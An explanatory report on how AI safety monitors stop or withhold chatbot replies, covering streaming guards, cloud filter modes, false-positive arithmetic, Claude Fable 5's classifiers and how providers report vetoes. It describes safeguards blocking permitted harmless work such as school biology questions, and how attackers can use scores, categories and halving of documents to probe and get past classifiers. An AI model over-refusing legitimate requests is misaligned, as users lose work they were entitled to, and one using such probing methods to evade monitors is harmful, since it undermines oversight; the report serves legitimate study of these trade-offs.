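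Anthropic's 2025 output classifier also predicts whether the full reply will be harmful, but in training, each opening gets the label of the one reply that followed it, so even "I" is labeled harmful if it begins a harmful reply. Averaging over 16 possible endings for each opening avoids this problem.

Kavumba and colleagues stop a reply only after two unsafe predictions in a row, a rule they took from the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. This keeps an isolated high score from stopping the reply, but it delays each stop by one token.

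In a test on 813 harmful replies, the largest version of StreamGuard stopped 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. The streaming Qwen3Guard of the same size stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. "On time" includes any stop up to the end of the first harmful sentence, because the benchmark marks harmful sentences but not the words that make them harmful. A user could therefore have read most of a dangerous sentence in a reply that the test counts as stopped on time. In 91% of the cases, the first harmful sentence was the reply's opening sentence, so the test provides little evidence about replies that turn harmful later.

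Every reply in this test is harmful, so the team also tested StreamGuard on harmless replies from XSTest, whose questions sound dangerous but aren't. StreamGuard stopped 4.5% of those. The team also retrained the monitor to predict the highest or the lowest of the 16 scores instead of the average, which changes how readily it stops a reply.

| Training target | Stopped on time | Stopped late | Missed | Harmless replies stopped |
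|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Training on the average score looks like a sensible compromise. Compared with the average, training on the highest score catches more harmful replies in time but stops 50% more harmless ones. Training on the lowest lets far more harmful text through and spares very few additional harmless replies.

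One objection to forecasting is that it stops replies for things the model hasn't written yet. If two of 16 likely endings are harmless, a monitor that acts on the other 14 will sometimes cut off a harmless answer. The forecast also depends on which models wrote the continuations. When the team used only a small Llama model, StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful replies on time, compared with 85.9% when it used only a small Qwen model. StreamGuard would presumably overestimate the risk for a service whose own model nearly always turns risky openings into refusals.

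### What early stopping does to harmless answers

Na tested ResponseGuard by feeding it harmful answers one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the guard scored the whole answer so far and stopped it once the score reached 0.5. It interrupted 95.0% of the harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. The median stop came 7% of the way in, which would be 56 tokens, or two to three sentences, into the 800-token reply. Na says this is because harmful answers usually get to the point in their first sentence or two.

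If the service holds each sentence until ResponseGuard has scored it, the user never sees the sentence that triggers the stop. A service that shows words as they are generated will already have displayed that sentence by the time the stop takes effect.

At the same threshold, ResponseGuard also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, far more than a commercial service would want. Na chose the threshold to stop harmful answers early. A service with a strict limit on false positives, such as 1%, would need a higher threshold and would catch fewer harmful answers. At a slightly higher threshold of 0.56, ResponseGuard still interrupted 94.3% of harmful answers and withheld 87.5% of the harmful text. Na gives no streaming results at a 1% limit, so it isn't clear how far the share of harmful answers interrupted would fall from 95%.

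Repeated checking makes a strict limit on false alarms harder to meet, because each new sentence is another chance for one, and a single alarm ends the reply. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of checks and the checks were independent, it would interrupt about 26% of harmless replies with 30 sentences. The actual share would be lower, because each check rereads the earlier sentences and so overlaps heavily with the ones before it. Still, a service that checks after every sentence can't simply reuse a threshold that works on finished replies.

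ResponseGuard at least produces scores that let a service adjust its threshold. In the reasoning monitor that Na compared it with, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, which leaves almost no room for adjustment. With false positives limited to 1%, that monitor kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harm.

Na suggests sending uncertain cases to a slower monitor, as in Anthropic's cascade, or to a person. ResponseGuard's error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when it left out the half of cases it was least confident about. In a live chat, the reply would pause while the second check runs. A pause of a second or two is much less annoying than wrongly stopping the reply, but with the reasoning monitor Na timed, the pause would last about 10 seconds.

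### Delayed checking on cloud services

By default, both Microsoft and Amazon check text before releasing it. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a cycle in which the service buffers some text, runs the filter on it, and either releases it or blocks it and ends the reply with an error. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes much the same procedure for Bedrock.

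Both companies also offer an asynchronous mode, which sends text to the customer's app immediately and runs the filter in the background. If the filter finds a violation, the service stops sending text. Microsoft warns that users may see harmful passages that the default mode would have blocked, and guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. AWS also warns that users may receive inappropriate text before the scan finishes, but it doesn't give a limit.

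In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The words go out one token at a time, before any check. The filter's first message about the reply covers nearly 1,000 characters and reports no hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. The next message flags the same stretch as protected text and the stream ends, but the app has already received the lyrics.

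Some safeguards don't work well once the text has been sent. AWS can't mask personal details in asynchronous mode, presumably because it would have to replace a name that the app has already received. Microsoft warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims, may not cover protected text that the filter flags late.

In 2024 Microsoft offered the delayed mode only as a preview to customers it had approved to modify their filters. It is now open to all customers, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, which recommends it for uses such as internal programming tools and creative writing assistants, and recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. Microsoft also tells developers who choose the delayed mode to write code that removes flagged text from the screen. It reports how much of the reply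 the filter has checked, so an app could display only that part, though this would bring back much of the delay the developer wanted to avoid.

The choppy text gives developers a reason to switch to asynchronous filtering. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a popular programming toolkit, describes streaming from Microsoft's service as slow and in big chunks. It says some users have reported fixing this by changing the filter to asynchronous mode. It also mentions a function that smooths the text as it arrives. This function seems the better remedy if the jerky display is the only problem, because the filter still checks all the text before users see it.

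Developers who use OpenAI's API directly face a similar choice. OpenAI warns that streaming makes moderation harder because incomplete replies are harder to evaluate. A developer can request moderation scores along with a reply, but the scores arrive only when the full text is ready. Anyone who wants to use them as a veto has to hold back the whole reply until then or remove it after users have started to see it.

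### Text that vanishes

Removing text after it appears can still protect an ordinary reader. Microsoft's limit of 1,000 characters is about 250 tokens, or roughly three seconds of output at 80 tokens a second. A person reads about a dozen words in that time, so an app that reacts promptly could remove most of a distressing passage before the user reads it. Removal offers little protection against someone who wants the text, because a screen recording or a simple program can save every word as it arrives. It therefore makes more sense for insults or gore than for weapon instructions.

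DeepSeek's chatbot became the best-known example after its R1 model came out in January 2025. Zeyi Yang of Wired asked it how the Chinese authorities treat journalists who report on sensitive topics. The chatbot began a long answer that mentioned censorship and detention. Just before the answer finished, a short message replaced all of it and suggested chatting about maths, coding and logic instead. Yang found that these deletions happened on DeepSeek's own service but not when other companies hosted the model, which suggests that a separate monitor was removing the answers. R1 also avoided some political subjects when it ran elsewhere, so the monitor accounted for only part of the censorship.

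In February 2023, Kevin Roose of the New York Times asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot what its darkest wishes would be, and it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. A generic error message then replaced the answer, apparently because of a safety filter. Roose had already read the answer, and he described it in his column.

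## How many harmless replies are blocked, and who bears it

There was some reason for the filter to remove Bing's answer about viruses and nuclear codes. But on many services, harmful replies are so rare that most of the replies blocked by even a very accurate monitor are probably harmless.

### Why most vetoes can be mistakes

Suppose a service generates 10 million replies a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor blocks 95% of the harmful replies and 0.05% of the harmless ones. The volumes and the 95% are assumptions, while the 0.05% matches a rate that Anthropic measured on its own traffic. The monitor would block 95 harmful replies and about 5,000 harmless ones a day, so about 1.9% of its vetoes would be correct. If it blocked 0.38% of harmless replies, another figure from Anthropic's research, it would make about 38,000 wrong vetoes a day, and about 0.25% of its vetoes would be correct.

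The general formula is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of replies that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. In the example, catching every harmful reply would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it. For half of the blocked replies to be harmful, the monitor could block only 95 harmless replies a day, or about one in 105,000.

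The share of harmful replies matters just as much. If 10,000 of the 10 million replies were harmful, the same monitor would make 9,500 correct vetoes and still only about 5,000 wrong ones, a precision of 66%. The share may well be this high for a policy against insults, but it is presumably much closer to the first case for a policy against nerve agents.

A company can estimate its monitor's precision fairly easily by having people review some of the stopped replies. If reviewers in the first example read 200 of them, they would expect to find about four harmful ones. Finding out what the monitor misses is much harder. Only five harmful replies a day get through, so reviewers would have to read about 2 million delivered replies to find one.

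### What the production figures measure

Both of Anthropic's percentages come from real traffic, but the two teams counted different things. For the 0.38%, Sharma and colleagues took 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro users and compared how often Claude refused with and without the chemical-weapons classifiers. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic says wasn't statistically significant.

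The classifiers almost certainly raised the refusal rate, because a classifier can add to the model's own refusals but can't remove any. The sample was too small to show by how much. Even if the classifiers caused all 19 refusals, 19 in 5,000 is compatible with a long-run rate from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

The rate also depends heavily on the policy. The team reported a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic when it applied the same method to a policy that covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well.

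The 0.05% is the share of queries flagged in a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores live traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues ran their finished system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They compare the result with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement.

Much of that gap may arise because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, and a conversation usually contains several. If a conversation has five queries, a rate of 0.05% per query comes to about 0.25% per conversation. Cunningham and colleagues also give production rates for all four of their designs, and these show a much smaller improvement.

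| Design | Share of production queries stopped |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 0.050% |

By this measure, the finished system stops about a third fewer queries than the old pair of classifiers and about a third more than the exchange classifier, which takes far more compute. The team had tuned both the old pair and the exchange classifier to stop 0.1% of WildChat conversations, yet on live traffic the old pair stops about twice as many queries. A threshold tuned on public data therefore gives only a rough idea of how often users will be blocked.

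A refusal rate divides all stops, including the correct ones, by all traffic, including the harmful part, so it isn't strictly a false-positive rate. The difference hardly matters in the example above, where 5,095 stops in 10 million replies give a refusal rate of 0.051% and the false-positive rate is 0.05%. The gap would be wider on a service that attracts more attackers. If a fifth of the stops were correct, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean a false-positive rate of about 0.04%.

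People can also disagree about which vetoes are wrong. If the policy forbids detailed toxicology, the company will count a blocked reply to a toxicology question as a correct veto, while the toxicologist who asked the question for a hospital will count it as a mistake.

### When a wrong veto is worth it

Low precision doesn't prove that a company has set the threshold badly, because the two kinds of error can differ enormously in cost. Call the cost of stopping a harmless reply c_FP and the cost of delivering a harmful one c_FN. If a reply has probability p of being harmful, stopping it costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and delivering it costs p × c_FN. Stopping is the cheaper choice when:

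p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If both errors are equally bad, the monitor should stop a reply only when it is more likely than not to be harmful. If missing a harmful reply is 99 times as bad as a wrong veto, the monitor should stop any reply with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. In the first example, the 5,000 wrong vetoes are justified as a group if missing a harmful reply is at least 53 times as bad as a wrong veto. Few people would dispute that ratio for nerve-agent instructions, but it would be hard to defend for swearing.

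The group average can hide many unjustified vetoes, though. Suppose 1,000 of the stopped replies scored just above the threshold, and only one of them was harmful. Raising the threshold to release them would be worthwhile unless that one reply would do more harm than 999 wrong vetoes, no matter how well the other vetoes performed.

It's also hard to apply the rule directly, because a classifier's score usually isn't the probability that the rule requires. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on a set in which half the examples are harmful, then uses it on traffic in which one reply in 100,000 is harmful. A score of 0.99 would mean a 99% probability of harm on the training set, but only about 0.1% on the live traffic.

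No one knows how much harm a missed weapon recipe does. Sharma and colleagues avoided the question by limiting how often the classifiers could block harmless replies. Besides the 5% limit on single WildChat questions, they allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful. Any such limit implies a judgment about how bad a missed recipe is relative to a blocked harmless reply, even if nobody writes it down.

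A wrong veto does less harm when there is a fallback, because the user still gets an answer. In the example with the 1% threshold, reducing that harm by four fifths lowers the threshold to about 0.2%. A more capable answering model also lowers the threshold, because its harmful replies could do more damage. A service that launches a powerful model with a good fallback therefore has a reason to block many more harmless requests than before, even if its classifier is just as accurate.

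The rule doesn't account for who is harmed by each kind of error. A wrong veto mostly harms the user, while a missed harmful reply mostly harms strangers. The company that chooses the threshold is affected by users' losses mainly when they complain or leave. For example, in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, says that his users wanted to rely less on Anthropic's Claude, partly because of its interventions.

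### One stop in a long session

Wrong vetoes add up over a long session, just as false alarms add up over the sentences of one reply. If each harmless exchange has probability p of triggering a veto and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong veto in n exchanges is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.05% of harmless replies are blocked, the chance of at least one block is about 5% over 100 exchanges and 39% over 1,000, and it passes 50% at about 1,390. Hardly anyone types 1,000 questions in one sitting, but an agent can call a model that often during a long job. If the agent's software retries with another model, a block may delay the job by a few seconds, but if it treats the block as a fatal error, the job may lose hours of work.

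Rates per session are hard to compare with rates per exchange because sessions vary in length. If a monitor acts in 5% of sessions, once in each, it acts in 0.05% of exchanges when every session has 100 of them and 0.5% when every session has 10.

Real errors aren't independent. If a classifier wrongly flags one question about cell division, it will probably flag the next, because the vocabulary is similar. A monitor that scores the whole conversation may also keep flagging replies because of an earlier passage that raised its score. For the same overall error rate, these repeated errors concentrate the burden on fewer people.

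Suppose 1,000 people have 100 exchanges each and the monitor wrongly vetoes 50 replies in total, a rate of 0.05%. If the errors were independent, about 49 people would lose at least one reply. If all 50 errors fell on ten biologists, they would lose an average of five of their 100 replies each and the other 990 people would lose none, but the company would still report a rate of 0.05%.

In an Anthropic paper, Sharma and colleagues write that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions than in ordinary traffic. Their classifiers covered only chemical weapons, but in June 2026 Anthropic released a model with much broader classifiers.

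### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Claude Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its replies), as well as the hidden limits on frontier AI work. The fallback was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

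Some people could have a very bad experience even with that average. If 4% of sessions involved biology and the classifiers fired in all of those sessions and no others, the average would be 4%.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The blocked queries included a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless.

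*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that the service switched to a weaker model when its writer asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after launch. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. The writer thought Fable's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

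An anonymous test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, was more systematic. The tester took 120 questions from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and told Fable 5 to reply with only the letter of the correct answer. Fable's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
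| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to rebuild its phosphocreatine stores after hard exercise. A one-letter reply can't contain anything dangerous, so the classifier must have been reacting to the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. These blocks are therefore closer to input checks than to output vetoes, though the user still loses the stronger model's answer.

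The tester deliberately chose subjects near the forbidden areas, so the 36% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users were blocked. The tester also emphasises that school biology was blocked more often than virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, a gap that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. Similarly, zero blocks in 45 questions doesn't rule out a rate of several per cent. Chance can't explain the gap between biology and mathematics, though, and the pattern fits Anthropic's own account of blocking nearly all of biology.

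There is much less evidence on harmless security work. The test found no blocks in computer security, but it used exam questions, and the monitor may have been designed to detect working code and long hacking tasks. On the blog of WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, one developer reported that the cybersecurity classifier had stopped them twice, both times on harmless prompts that touched on security, and that the biology classifier never had.

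Anthropic defends the broad biology block by saying that the alternative was to hold Fable back from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Biologists still had Opus 4.8, so they didn't lose anything they'd had before. But biologists, along with students and patients who only wanted to understand a textbook or a blood test, bore nearly all the burden of a decision that mostly benefited other people.

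### Later versions

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. The team had rewritten the policy to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

If the mix of questions stayed the same and the new classifier stopped nothing that the launch classifier had let through, at least 85% of the old fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now allows Fable to answer. Measured against the revised policy, the launch classifier's precision in biology was therefore at most about 15%.

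Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version on 1 September, applies the 85% only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, the 15% limit doesn't hold for biology as a whole, and working scientists gained much less than students. Fable still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, and Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

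Anthropic argues that harmless and harmful work can be almost identical in these fields. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. More careful training can teach a classifier to allow questions about cell walls, but it can't reveal who is asking about a toxin or why, so better classifiers alone probably won't solve the researchers' problem.

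Anthropic expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to meet about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the classifier has become more accurate. The safeguards still redirect penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits, and searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

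Anthropic also tested the classifiers on defensive work, such as writing secure code, fixing known flaws and responding to attacks. According to its *System Card* (2026), it sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than those of Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, which fits the cost rule. As a result, defenders are wrongly blocked more often on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even though it could help them more.

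All of these comparisons come from Anthropic and describe relative changes. A 60% cut still leaves 40% of the interventions, but without the starting rate, a security engineer can't tell whether that means one a month or one an hour.

### Costs for developers and testers

How disruptive a mistaken block is also depends on how someone reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback was automatic. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the same flag produced only a refusal through the API unless the developer had enabled a fallback. The MMLU tester got an error from Claude Code instead of an answer, and warns that one such error can halt a whole job when several agents work together.

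Researchers comparing models could also have credited Fable 5 with answers from the weaker Opus 4.8 if they didn't search the logs, because Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Through the API, a tester who enabled no fallback would have had no answer to score.

Anthropic's benchmark results give some idea of how much the safeguards lower performance. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards. The gap may partly be noise, and some of the affected tasks may involve work that the policy is meant to block. Fable 5.1 still scored higher than Opus 5, which got 52.3%, so a typical programmer would be better off with Fable 5.1 despite its heavier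 safeguards.

Each stop by the safeguards lowered the score more on two other benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and AutomationBench, which covers business workflows. Fable 5 scored zero on any task in which the safeguards intervened. In Anthropic's other tests, Opus models completed the stopped tasks, so a stop might lower the score very little if the task was easy enough for Opus.

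### A cap on refusals in China

Companies choose their own limits on blocking harmless replies in all of these cases, but China has a national technical standard that sets one. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, contains basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025, according to the translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

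According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a service must keep a bank of at least 500 legitimate questions, and when testers sample 300 of them, it may refuse no more than 5%, or 15 questions. It must also keep at least 500 questions that it should refuse, and refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The 5% cap applies to the whole service, so a wrong refusal counts whether it comes from the answering model or a separate monitor.

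The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* lists the standard as a recommended national standard, so it isn't binding law, although Tech Jacks Solutions says that Chinese regulators refer to such standards when they enforce AI rules. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The cap is also loose compared with the rates Anthropic reports. A service that only just met both limits would look good in the test, with 285 correct refusals and 15 wrong ones. At the same rate, in the earlier example of 10 million replies a day, it would refuse about 500,000 harmless questions to stop 95 harmful ones. Its rate on everyday traffic would probably be lower, assuming the test questions are more sensitive than what most people ask. The sample is also so small that a service with a true rate of 7% would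 pass about one time in ten. But the test could still catch a service that refuses an entire harmless subject, as Fable 5 did with school biology, if the question bank had enough questions on it.

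## What users and developers are told when a reply is withheld

A biologist whose harmless question sets off a monitor can rephrase it, try another model or complain, but only if someone tells her that the monitor withheld the reply. Services vary widely in how much they disclose, partly because details that help her may also help someone looking for weaknesses in the monitor.

### What a notice can contain

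In the simplest notice, the service states only that it withheld something, as in OpenAI's "This content can't be shown." The notice keeps users from blaming a bad connection. It also confirms to anyone probing the monitor that the attempt failed, though they would usually have guessed that from the missing reply.

A short notice can mislead users by pointing to the wrong cause. OpenAI runs extra checks on some requests about cybersecurity and biology, and either the current request or the user's recent activity can trigger them. The checks may then run for a time on all the user's requests to certain models, on any subject. An older notice mentioned "multiple flags" in the user's conversations, so the user could tell that the latest question might not be the problem. The newer one says that "this request" needs additional checks, which could lead someone to rewrite a harmless question.

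A category such as "cyber" or "bio" helps users work out which part of a request led to the veto. Suppose a programmer at a hospital asks for code to manage a database of pathogen samples, and the reply is withheld. If the category is "bio", rewriting the part about code won't help, but describing the samples as "items" might. An attacker can use the category in the same way to find out which part of a disguised request still needs disguising.

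Naming the rule helps more, because the user can change the request to comply with it. Anthropic comes close to this with its category for attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. It says these blocks usually come from prompts that tell the model to write out its private reasoning, for example in a "scratchpad" section before the answer. It adds that the instruction may be in a tool description, where a developer might not think to look, and suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer instead. A competitor who wants the reasoning also learns which phrasing to avoid, but most people blocked under this rule probably just copied a popular prompting technique.

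A notice could also mark the passage that triggered the monitor. Suppose a user submits a document of 64 sentences and one of them sets off the monitor. If the notice doesn't identify the sentence, the user can find it by testing half the document, then repeatedly halving the part that contains the problem. This takes six requests. An attacker can do the same, so marking the sentence spares honest users a tedious search while saving an attacker only six requests. The argument is weaker for a classifier that scores a whole exchange, because several innocent-looking sentences may set it off together. Halving the document would then fail, and marking the passage would help an attacker more.

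Explaining an output veto is also difficult because the passage at fault may be in the reply, so quoting it would deliver part of the withheld text. The service could describe the passage instead, but another model or a person would have to write a description that is specific enough to be useful without revealing the withheld content.

Some services return scores, which are probably the most useful information an attacker could get. In Google's sample of a blocked reply on its cloud platform, the filter gives a probability of 0.954 for dangerous content and 0.110 for hate speech. An attacker who tries 20 wordings and gets only plain blocks can't tell which came closest to passing, but with scores, they can keep the wording that lowered 0.95 to 0.75 and improve on it. Google's documentation describes the scores as rounded to one decimal place, but its samples show eight, so even tiny improvements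 would be visible. Revealing scores matters less here than it would for a weapons classifier, because these filters cover everyday categories such as harassment and customers can turn them off.

Finally, the notice can include instructions for contesting the decision. OpenAI asks users to send its support team the exact safety message, the time, a short description of the task with sensitive details removed, and the request ID if they have one. With the ID, staff can find the case without asking the user to resend the text. These instructions reveal almost nothing about the classifier, so a service has little reason to omit them other than the work of answering appeals.

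### The fullest explanations

OpenAI gives its most detailed notices when a monitor suspects that an agent has misunderstood its user. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the company can pause a conversation with its Astra models if the agent seems to be accessing or sending sensitive data, or making destructive changes, in ways the user didn't intend. The user can open "Review findings", read an explanation, compare it with what the agent did, and in some cases let the conversation continue.

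OpenAI can be open here because the user isn't suspected of wrongdoing. Someone whose agent is about to delete the wrong folder has good reason to want the monitor to work. By contrast, a detailed explanation of why a monitor stopped a question about toxins might reach someone who intends to poison people.

But OpenAI may be unable to give details on mobile, or when a customer has arranged for it not to retain data, and in those cases the user can't resume the chat. OpenAI also sends alerts to developers. According to its reference page, the reason given in an alert is a "customer-safe description" derived from one of four broad error types. The reason is empty for customers with zero data retention. Those customers presumably handle some of the most sensitive data and have the most to lose from an unintended transfer, but they may be told the least about it.

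### Claude Fable 5's three cases

How much people learned about a veto on Claude Fable 5 depended on how they accessed the model. Section 1.5 of Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes three arrangements.

The web, desktop and mobile apps fall back to Opus automatically and show which model answered, so the user knows to expect a weaker reply. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever its cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation classifiers caused a switch. The promise didn't cover the safeguard against frontier AI development, which was hidden at first. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, two days after publishing it, to describe a fallback to Opus for that area too.

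By default, the API returns a refusal with a category. The developer's own program can then send the request to another model, or the developer can set Anthropic's servers to do so automatically. A developer may have good reasons to prefer a plain block. For example, a company that has tested its medical software with one model might rather show an error than an answer from a model it hasn't tested.

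Some other Claude interfaces always fall back to Opus, and users can't change this. The service emits a session event, a machine-readable record that the switch happened. The system card doesn't name these interfaces or say whether they display the event. If the event is only logged, many users will never see it.

OpenAI gives users more choice when its extra checks slow down a request. Its coding tool Codex may offer a button to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model, though users can also wait for the stronger one. OpenAI says the button won't switch models silently. Unlike Fable's fallback, the offer comes before the outcome is known, so a user may accept a weaker answer to a request that would have passed the checks.

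The first time Anthropic's API automatically falls back to another model, the response names the model that answered and marks where one model took over from the other. In a streamed reply, Opus may continue from Fable's unfinished text in the same answer. If the developer isn't streaming, the service discards Fable's partial text and Opus answers without it, but the developer still pays for the discarded text.

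The fallback is harder to detect on later turns. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic's servers send further requests in it straight to the fallback model for about an hour, to avoid paying for attempts that Fable's classifiers would probably stop again. These replies carry no handoff marker, because no model has declined anything on that turn. The name of the answering model and the usage record still show the fallback, but an app that looks only for the marker would warn its user once and then present Opus's answers as Fable's for about an hour.

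### How the providers report a stop

Developers who use several providers have to handle different signals for a veto. Web services answer each request with a status code, where 200 means success and 400 or above means an error. Some providers return an error code for a veto, while others return a success code and report the veto inside the response.

| Service | How a stop appears | Reason given | Text written before the stop |
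|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Code 200, stop reason "refusal" | Category and a sentence, or neither | May already have been streamed; developer should discard it |
| OpenAI Responses API | Incomplete reply marked "content_filter", or an error | Error code, such as "bio_policy" | May already have been streamed |
| Gemini API | Error 400 | Reason code | Blocked text not returned |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Finish reason such as "SAFETY" | Category and scores | Cleared from the response |
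| Azure OpenAI | Error | Category | Earlier segments may have been streamed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | Code 200, stop reason "refusal" | Category | As with the Claude API |

OpenAI is the clearest about whether the model refused or a filter withheld its reply. According to OpenAI's *Get a model response*, a refusal arrives as a separate kind of content with the model's explanation, while a filtered reply counts as incomplete. On Anthropic's API, developers can't always tell the two apart, because both carry the label "refusal" and the category may be empty.

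The Gemini API is less clear about what was blocked. According to Google, the code "safety" can mean that the filter blocked either the question or the reply. In its sample message, Google tells the developer to modify the input and retry, but if the filter blocked only the reply, asking the same question again might work. Three other codes, including "jailbreak", apply only to the input. The filters that customers can adjust are off by default on recent Gemini models, but Google always blocks some content, such as material that endangers children.

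When Microsoft blocks a prompt or a reply, it returns an error that names the content category, but the category doesn't always seem to reach the developer. In a forum post, *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a developer describes an automated research job on Microsoft's cloud that stopped with "content filter" as the only reason. The developer couldn't find anything objectionable in the files the job was reading, and asked whether the intermediate results could be logged to give a clue. This is a single report, but such a bare reason is least useful for a long research job, which may have read hundreds of passages before the filter stopped it.

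On Amazon Bedrock, Claude's own classifiers produce much the same signal as on Anthropic's API. AWS's sample explanation, unlike Anthropic's, names the document behind the rule, Anthropic's Usage Policy. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns customers that the model refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models and advises them to handle refusals as "a primary response path". Bedrock's guardrails, which customers configure themselves, use a different stop reason, "guardrail_intervened", so a program that checks only for "refusal" would miss it.

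### Who pays for a stopped reply

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic didn't charge for refusals that arrived before any output or count them towards the customer's rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time. Anthropic now counts every refusal towards the limits and charges for some. Refusals in biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction cost the same as any other request, while those in cybersecurity and "general harms" are free if the model hasn't written anything yet. If a classifier stops a reply partway through, the developer pays for the input and the text already streamed, whatever the category.

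Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories with low volumes of false positives. Charging lets it keep giving useful notices while making each probe cost money, but the charge isn't much of a deterrent by itself. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request of 412 tokens, the length in Anthropic's sample, costs about 0.4 cents, and 10,000 of them cost about $41. An honest user deep into a long job, whose agent sends 100,000 tokens of history with each request, would pay $1 for a single refusal before any discount for repeated text, far more than an attacker pays for a short probe.

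A low number of false positives also doesn't mean a low rate. If few people send Fable biology questions because it has a reputation for blocking them, few people will be wrongly blocked, however bad the classifier is. According to Anthropic's table, beneficial life-science work can trigger the category, and a scientist who is blocked by mistake now pays for the request.

OpenAI's pages on its safety checks don't mention charges. Google's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, a pricing page from 2025, says the company charges only for requests that return code 200. Under that rule, an error would be free, but Google could still charge for a request that returns code 200 with the reply blanked out by the filter. Google's sample of a blocked reply counts 38 tokens, all from the prompt, so the customer may not pay for the missing text. Microsoft's cost guidance has told customers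 to expect charges for filtered requests because its servers have already done the processing.

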